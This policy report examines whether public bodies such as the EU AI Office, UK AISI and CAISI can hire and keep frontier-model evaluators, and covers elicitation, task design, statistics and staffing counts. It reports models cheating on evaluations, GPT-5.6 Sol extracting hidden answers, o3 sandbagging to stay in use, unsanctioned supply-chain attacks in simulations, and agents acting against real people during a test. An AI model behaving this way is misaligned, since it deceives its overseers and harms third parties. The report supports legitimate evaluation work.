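# Government capacity to hire and keep frontier model evaluation experts

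## Which public bodies test frontier models, and why they need specialists

Since 2023, a number of governments have set up public bodies to test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time. Testers try to find abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, before the public gets the model. Few people can do this work well, and the companies that build the models also want to hire them. How well anyone outside those companies can check their claims therefore depends largely on whether governments can hire and keep these specialists.

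The main tool is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, usually in a field where the ability could cause serious harm. It can be as simple as a set of chemistry questions marked by software. It can also give the model tools and a task on a computer. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model must find an item the testers have hidden in a target system. A red team is a group that attacks a system on behalf of its owner or a regulator to find weaknesses, for instance by trying to bypass the safeguards that should make a model refuse.

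### What a government learns by testing for itself

Developers test their own models and publish results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in October 2024, gives several reasons for governments to test them too. An outside tester has no stake in the result and can choose to examine risks that the developer's report leaves out. A government can also use sensitive information about hostile groups and their likely methods to design its tests. By running similar tests on successive models, it can track how fast abilities grow across the industry.

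UK AISI was arguing for its own usefulness, but its later results support much of its argument. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which affects how much any evaluator's scores can be trusted. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also found that, on cyber tasks, two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched leading companies' closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer's report on its own model would not normally include that comparison.

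These tests do not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for that. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who find nothing may have failed to draw the ability out. The results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

### The AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position of the public testers. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers rather than only ask them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as a sequence. Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance documents. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a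 model itself, and can request access through a software interface or to the source code to do so. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To enforce these powers, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

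Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of member-state representatives. It also needs one of the two grounds listed in the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. Either the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU), in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf.

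It is still unclear how hard the AI Office will press developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office said in an official FAQ that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and can turn to its formal powers if those do not settle its concerns. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

UK AISI started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. For most of its life it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in July 2026 the government broke up that department and announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in a fact sheet titled *Machinery of Government changes*. UK AISI has no statutory power, so it tests models before release under voluntary agreements and has no legal remedy if a developer declines. It can offer developers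 the help described in its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, in which its specialists look for vulnerabilities in the companies' systems and help strengthen the safeguards.

The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency (NIST, 2025). Its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the Associated Press used that name on 30 November 2026 in a report that WSOC-TV carried. The change very probably follows from a presidential order that tells agencies to drop the words "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware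 covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's news items still use the more familiar name, CAISI.

According to NIST, CAISI is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. Another of its tasks, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, has little to do with measurement. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews of their models before release.

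Companies work with CAISI voluntarily, but other parts of the US government have much stronger powers over them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic then suspended access for all customers because it saw no simple way to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributed the reversal to "recurring flip-flopping" rather than a settled policy.

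Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have institutes of a similar kind. They matter here mostly as comparisons.

### Legal power without people

A public body needs specialists to exercise its right to evaluate models. Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model could not help an amateur make a pathogen. It can obtain the developer's test report under Article 91, but someone must judge whether the tests were hard enough to support the claim. If they were not, someone must write a better test, run it through whatever access the office has secured, and defend the result against the developer's experts. The compliance dialogues require the same skill to a lesser degree, since an official who cannot tell a strong test from a weak one will learn only what the developer chooses to explain. Outside experts can do some of the work, but the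 office still has to set their task and assess their findings.

In May 2026, Christoph called the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators it could draw on as even smaller. By contrast, he said, the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began with more staff and years of experience in competition cases. He was judging from outside the office before its powers took effect, and staff figures are needed to check his assessment.

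Public bodies also need specialists because the tests themselves carry risk. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and published an account of the security changes it had made since. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. AISI is one of the most experienced public testers, so a body that assembles a team in a hurry should expect worse incidents.

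### Skilled people without access

UK AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models, according to Bloomberg's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, carried by NDTV Profit. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, and that it released findings six days after the model was announced. By September, with similar staff, the institute could not test the newest version.

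Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missed evaluation in a letter to a parliamentary committee and added that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

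Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until US officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If that is right, the obstacle came from a partner government, despite the agreement AISI had announced in April 2024 with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

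On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, after work with the US government. He confirmed that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but not Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that the announcement did not specify all the models under test. None of the posts that AISI listed up to 26 October mentions Mythos 5.1 in its title or summary. The general arrangement therefore seems to be back in place, but the public record does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1, the model that started the dispute.

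Narayan did not claim that the arrangement was secure either. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, had gone further in September. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he called any UK strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts somewhat against him, but a concession that one government can withdraw at will is weak evidence about the next two years. Other institutes have the same worry. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reported that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted earlier warning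 from the US government before it acted this way again.

A statute like the EU's might not have solved the British problem. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model that Anthropic offers only to organisations in the United States may fall outside them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

Access and skill affect each other where testing is voluntary. A developer has more reason to share a model early if the testers are likely to find a flaw that its own staff missed. In the letter, De Zoete credited UK AISI's access to its "trusted relationships" with the companies, and people who know the work sustain such relationships. An institute that lost its best red-teamers would have less to offer in exchange for the next model. The AI Office depends less on goodwill, but it too will get more from a dialogue if the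 developer's engineers consider its staff competent.

### What "enough" would mean

A public body's total headcount is a poor guide to whether it has enough evaluators. The AI Office, for example, employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, health and innovation policy as well as AI safety. This report is mainly concerned with technical staff, the researchers and engineers who design, run or interpret tests. Even they are not interchangeable, since someone good at testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks may know nothing about biological viruses.

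How many specialists a body needs depends on its workload. In UK AISI's 2024 scheme, light, automated tests took one to two weeks including checks and reporting, tests with manual work took another one to two weeks, and a full examination by expert red-teamers took several weeks. A tester who works before release has to fit this into the developer's timetable, often for several kinds of risk at once. The AI Office instead reviews documents from many developers, holds dialogues, runs evaluations where the documents fall short, and from August 2027 covers older models as well. In the draft that Christoph described, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, would have added the supervision of many AI systems that developers build on their own models.

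Public bodies also need to keep their evaluators. An evaluator who leaves after a year may have only just learned the test suite, and comparing one generation of models with the next requires someone who remembers how the earlier tests were run. Each body therefore needs to hire enough technical staff in each field of risk it covers to test, in the time available, the models it has a duty or an invitation to test, and to keep those staff long enough to test the models that follow.

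## What skill a credible capability evaluation takes

A model may fail a capability evaluation because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little computing time or a badly written task. The score can be the same in either case. Much of the skill in this work is in working out which cause applies, so a government needs more than a set of test questions and someone to run them.

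### Elicitation

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to elicit better performance from a trained model. Testers can write prompts that lead the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. They can also place it in an agent scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly so it can act, see the result and try again. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also cites research estimating that such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

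Testers of dangerous abilities want to know what a determined user could get a model to do, since a criminal group will not stop at the first failed prompt. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind aim to match the performance that a motivated bad actor could reach through prompting, extra computing time and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They acknowledge that this sets no clear stopping point, because someone can always improve the result a little more. Testers could work harder than any likely attacker to be safe, but the researchers think that would probably waste effort. An evaluator therefore has to judge how hard an attacker would try, which depends partly on the people and money involved.

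### How far elicitation moves a score

In one of the most careful recent measurements, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They kept the scaffold the same and gave each attempt a far larger budget than usual, 5 to 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The software summarised earlier work when the model's working memory filled up, and the model could submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts the software told it whether each answer was right.

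Raising budgets above what published evaluations usually allow increased the average score by about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), and by 0.3 to 1.3 points on the other three. Results varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On all five benchmarks, allowing repeated submissions and counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores by 6 to 17 points, although some of that gain comes from giving credit for any correct answer among many.

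The gains in software engineering are small partly because published evaluations in that field already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25 percent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget was 10 million tokens rather than 1 million. A tester who used only the lower limit would have missed this improvement.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a single-author preprint, varied the scaffold instead. It compares three scaffolds across five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points.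 For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 to 6 points. The simplest scaffold also came with slightly different tools, so comparisons with it don't isolate the scaffold's effect. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off.

Elicitation skill still seems to matter as models improve, at least on hard tasks. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets by solving harder tasks. Elicitation skill may matter less for other kinds of test. Starace cites a large 2026 study by Gringras that found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same.

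### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

One of UK AISI's own tests, a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", illustrates most of the stages of an evaluation. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

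The first step in building this test was to choose a threat, which meant deciding who might misuse a model, with what skills and resources, and which ability would make the difference. AISI chose an attacker who already has a way into a small, undefended company network and wants to control all of it. Making that choice well takes a cyber specialist who knows how real intrusions unfold. A test on pathogens would need a biologist who knows which laboratory steps amateurs fail at. Testers without such knowledge are likely to measure whatever is easiest to measure. AISI notes that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

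To build the tasks, a software engineer then sets up the machines, and the specialist supplies realistic weaknesses and decides what counts as progress. With 32 milestones, testers can see how far a failed attempt got. They also need to know how hard the tasks are for people. For its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on more than a third and used expert estimates for the rest.

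Writing a simple question-and-answer test takes subject knowledge too. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, point out that software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but open answers give a fuller picture of what a model can do and need a marking scheme written by someone who knows the field. AISI has sought outside help with building tests. In *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, Wang, Arbeid and colleagues set out the institute's offer of rewards for new evaluations of autonomous systems.

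Poor task design can make a result almost meaningless, even when the testers are experienced. AISI built a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", around the technology that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI learned little about how the model would handle the industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither simulation has active defenders or a penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

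### Tools, scaffold and computing budget

Next, the testers connect the model to its tools and put it in a scaffold. This takes an engineer who has worked with language-model agents and can see when a tool's output confuses the model or a prompt leads it to stop too early. The work can be slow. According to Starace, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of task length, and less on the others. Uneven tuning can make one model look better than another only because the testers worked harder on it.

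A new institute does not have to write all its own software. AISI made Inspect, its toolkit for building and running evaluations, freely available in May 2024, and in June 2026 it published a playbook of its engineering practices. Starace used Inspect, as did McFadyen and colleagues. But someone still has to understand the software. Starace had to modify Inspect before Google's model could use the same combination of tools as the other models.

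Testers must also decide how much computing the model may use. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete the attack. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the budget changes a model's estimated "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. For the best models, the horizon at 80 percent success rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

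A single attempt at a shorter task costs little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt costs about $10 and the most expensive costs under $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of the cyber suite in McFadyen and colleagues' paper, would cost about $3,550 per model. Higher success rates quickly become expensive, because each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points.

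AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget at which each success costs least. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but an attacker with a state's resources might spend well beyond that budget. A researcher also has to judge whether a score has stopped rising because the model has reached its limit or because of how it was tested. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on turns and poor handling of the model's working memory can create a false plateau.

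The testers must also decide how much feedback the model gets. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 25 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, and by 9 points when it did not. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a pathogen may have to wait. The right amount of feedback therefore depends on the threat, and an engineer who chooses it without asking the specialist may get it wrong.

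### Running the test and reading the transcripts

Running thousands of attempts is mainly a job for software engineers, whose mistakes can look like weaknesses in the model. Starace planned 6,255 attempts and completed 5,907. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete, mostly because of a fault in the software that passed data to the model provider. That fault halved the scaffold's measured effect on Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions and inflated it from 3 points to 13 on the easier ones.

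The engineers must also contain the model while it works, which is partly a security job, as the unsanctioned actions by agents at UK AISI in 2026 showed. AISI's July 2026 job advertisement for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* lists duties that include examining new evaluation systems for possible threats, isolating environments and preparing responses to incidents.

After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. Some of those errors are the model's own, and others arise because the tool, the scaffold and the test environment do not work together properly. Evaluators cannot tell these apart from the score alone. The same paper describes a cyber evaluation in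 which UK AISI researchers found that they were underestimating a model because it kept refusing, either by ending the test abruptly or by no longer engaging with the task.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that readers of a transcript check whether the tools kept working throughout, whether the model could see the correct answers, and whether the marking software rejected an answer that meant the same as the right one. Even specialists may find such faults late. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of AI agents, had to drop one scaffold from its analysis because a major bug in it was discovered only after the evaluations had finished.

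UK AISI produces thousands of these transcripts, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Software can flag the suspicious ones, but people still have to check the results, as the leaderboard team did with a sample. The checkers need knowledge of both the subject being tested and machine learning. A cyber specialist will notice that the model had already found a workable attack when the target machine crashed. A machine-learning researcher is more likely to notice that an apparently confused model was refusing.

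A refusal also hides what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. If the developer does not supply a version without safeguards, the testers need a red team to get past them. UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. A less skilled team might have given up and reported that the safeguards held.

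### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

Testers may still face a difficult decision when the runs are over, as METR did in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To estimate the model's time horizon at 50 percent success, METR set it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

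METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes raised it past 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate, even though the model and its recorded behaviour were the same in all three cases.

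Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has some justification. Counting them as failures seems fair because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but this understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task without cheating. Discarding them avoids assuming either way but loses evidence on long tasks, where evidence is scarcest. Counting them as successes is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of programming skill, though the ability to get around a task's restrictions matters for security.

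METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable given the available evidence, but it made an independent evaluator partly dependent on the developer's own numbers. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so careful work on them at the start might have reduced the cheating, though we can't tell from this evaluation by how much.

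Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites tests by Apollo, another evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on scientific questions to remain in use. Sandbagging is harder to catch than a broken tool because the transcript may look like a genuine failure.

Detecting it depends more clearly on frontier machine-learning researchers than most other parts of an evaluation do. It takes people who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour and, ideally, access to more than the model's final answers. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR the model's unedited reasoning text. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a June 2026 advertisement for its Model Transparency team, describes work on models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. The team also looks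 for signs of deception in a model's internal workings.

### Uncertainty and the write-up

A statistician would be careful with the two results on The Last Ones. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. With 6 in 10, it is about 26 to 88 percent. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 37 percent chance of a difference at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. These attempts alone do not show that the newer checkpoint is better. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, is stronger evidence.

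Repeating the test would narrow those intervals but not make up for a shortage of tasks. AISI's estimates for long cyber tasks rest on only six that take people eight hours or more, and few experts have provided timings for them. Running the same six a hundred more times would reveal little about other long tasks. To account for chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each run, AISI resamples its tasks and runs 1,000 times and measures how much the estimate varies. A statistician is most useful before the test, when the team can still add tasks or attempts.

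The write-up has to give readers enough detail to judge the result, including the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts and any attempts the testers excluded. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a range of budgets so that readers can see whether performance was still rising. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them. Registration matters in a case like METR's because a team that sets its rule for handling cheating before seeing the scores cannot pick the rule that gives the result it wants. Two of the protocol's authors work at the AI Office, so the office has at least some staff who know these problems well.

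The writer must also explain the limits of the tester's independence. METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had reviewed its post before publication. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

### Which specialists can do which work

A good software engineer can do much of this work without having trained a frontier model. Building the test environment, connecting tools, running attempts and keeping the system secure are all familiar software tasks. Software engineers can now do some of the elicitation too. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and still found large gains on some benchmarks. An engineer with Inspect and enough budget could repeat much of what they did.

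Researchers decide what the results mean and find abilities that the simple methods miss. Their work includes fine-tuning a model for a test, judging whether a plateau is real and investigating possible sandbagging. UK AISI divides the work similarly in *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline. Its research scientists typically choose the questions, design the experiments and take responsibility for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems and make them fast, reliable and reproducible. Staff can combine the roles or alternate between them.

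Specialists in cyber, biology and chemistry matter most when the team chooses the threat, writes the tasks and decides what counts as success, and the team needs them again to review the transcripts. A statistician can more easily serve several teams, since the same methods apply to a cyber test and a chemistry test. The hardest decisions often need two of these experts together. For example, deciding whether a model cheated on a cyber task takes one person who knows what a legitimate attack looks like and another who knows how models exploit tests.

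The two European bodies advertise for these skills differently. The table compares three UK AISI advertisements with the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It omits the rules on who may apply.

| Skill | UK AISI: red team, Model Transparency and security posts | AI Office: Technology Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model research | Hands-on research experience; for the red team, preferably publications at leading conferences | Experience in areas such as large-scale training, language models or agents |
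| Evaluation and red-teaming | Useful experience for research posts | A listed specialism, together with safety monitoring and risk assessment |
| Software engineering | Production-quality code; for Model Transparency engineers, experience with language models at scale | Complex AI systems, or strong general software engineering and an interest in AI |
| Security | A strong engineer drawn to security; a career in it is not necessary | A listed specialism, including the assessment of offensive abilities |
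| Knowledge of a threat | Not a separate requirement in these posts | Specialists in loss of control, cyber, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Statistics | No separate post | No separate specialism, though some candidates would run experiments or make forecasts |
| Audit and regulation | Not a requirement | A listed specialism; enforcement experience is an advantage |

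UK AISI recruits for particular teams and describes the research in detail. For the Model Transparency job, it also asks candidates to show they can supervise AI agents and check their work. The AI Office puts ten specialisms into one call and invites people to apply if they fit at least one or bring a complementary mix. Its list is broader and covers threat specialists better than these three British advertisements, though UK AISI may recruit such people through other posts. The call does not show how many places will go to people who can design and run a difficult evaluation.

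The jobs differ as well. An AI Office specialist may develop tests and run evaluations, but also investigate breaches of the law, follow the market and deal with companies. Some of that work uses the same knowledge, but a specialist who spends half the week on case files has less time to learn how the newest models behave. Neither employer advertises for a statistician by name, which is a little surprising given how much the published results depend on small samples.

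### Whether evaluators need experience inside an AI company

Some of the necessary knowledge is easiest to acquire at a developer. Staff there train the largest models, see many unpublished failed experiments and know which scaffold suits their own model. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside assessors. UK AISI evidently values this background. It says on its home page that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the Model Transparency post, it lists experience with models of around 100 billion parameters or more as useful for engineers, and few people outside the companies have worked at that scale.

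Yet none of the three UK AISI advertisements requires candidates to have worked at an AI company, and neither does the AI Office's call. The British research posts ask for hands-on experience with language models, which candidates can also gain at universities and non-profits. The security engineer post does not require a career in security. Advertisements show only whom an employer will consider, and the people it hires may have different backgrounds. But Xander Davies, who leads the red team that got past OpenAI's safeguards in about six hours, joined the institute after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times reported that his colleagues came from intelligence agencies and universities as well as companies.

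To test the objection directly, researchers would give the same model to two equally funded teams, one with company veterans and one without, and compare what they found. None of the studies above did this. UK AISI's record cannot answer the question either, because its teams include both company veterans and others, and its successes do not show which members were essential.

On this evidence, a public body probably benefits from having a few people who have trained frontier models, especially for fine-tuning, detecting sandbagging and challenging a developer's account of its own system. The staff who build network simulations, write chemistry tasks or calculate confidence intervals do not all need that background.

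Experience at an AI company also goes out of date, and it does not replace access to information about current models. According to the New York Times, UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. A former OpenAI engineer at the institute would know how the company worked when they left, but would still need OpenAI's cooperation to learn how it built its latest model.

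## How many evaluators governments have, and how many the work needs

Public bodies rarely say how many of their staff design, run or interpret tests. They publish a total headcount, the size of a unit or a round number of "technical staff", and press reports often treat these as the same thing.

### Staff at the AI Office

The clearest breakdown of the AI Office's staff dates from late July 2026, just before its enforcement powers took effect. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) put the total at 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. About half the office therefore works in the two units that enforce the AI Act, and the safety unit is mainly responsible for testing.

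Other reports from that week differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the safety unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article relaying Politico's reporting, gave 37. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the two units together. A few arrivals, departures or part-time posts could easily explain the differences.

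Not everyone in the AI Office's safety unit can run a difficult test. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Her reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, suggests that the unit has about 20 to 40 technical staff. That fits an earlier count in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which says the Commission hired 27 technology specialists for the whole office in two rounds in 2024. The technical staff also spend some of their time reading documents and talking to companies.

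A higher total of about 165 has circulated since August. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, reached it by including 40 unfilled posts for which the European Commission had only begun to recruit. That total implies a starting point of 125, a figure from the Commission's web page that was already out of date. Adding the 40 posts to the July total would give about 185. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech article, instead undercounts by treating the 36 members of one unit as the EU's entire enforcement staff.

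The new posts are also less certain than some reports suggested. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the EU was already expanding the office by 38 people. Soares reported that the Commission had proposed those posts and that they depended on the 2027 EU budget. Politis expected about 40 contract posts to become available across the two units during 2027. Nair lists technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals among the new posts. No public breakdown gives the share of each, but if 36 percent were technical, as at UK AISI in 2025, the office would gain about 14 people who might work on tests.

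The office has missed its staffing targets before. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) put the number at about 85 in December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported 100 staff in May 2025 and a plan to reach 140 by the end of the year. By September the office had more than 125 and planned to hire another 35 within months. In November, Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. Virkkunen's June 2026 reply confirmed a total above 140, two years after the original target date.

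Between December 2024 and July 2026 the office grew by about 60 people, or roughly three a month net of departures. At that pace, it would need about a year to add 38 more. The 2027 plan is therefore realistic if the money arrives on time, but the two units would still have only about 110 people.

### Staff at UK AISI and CAISI

The UK AI Security Institute said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. Its website has since put the number of technical staff at more than 100. Yet in May 2026 a New York Times report in The Indian Express said the institute had "roughly 100 employees".

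The newspaper's figure most likely covers only technical staff. Otherwise, the institute would have lost about 150 people in nine months while its technical team grew. The website lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately from the 100-plus technical staff, so the total must be higher. The page is undated, but it names an interim director who served before Henry de Zoete, so it probably describes the institute in the first half of 2026 or earlier.

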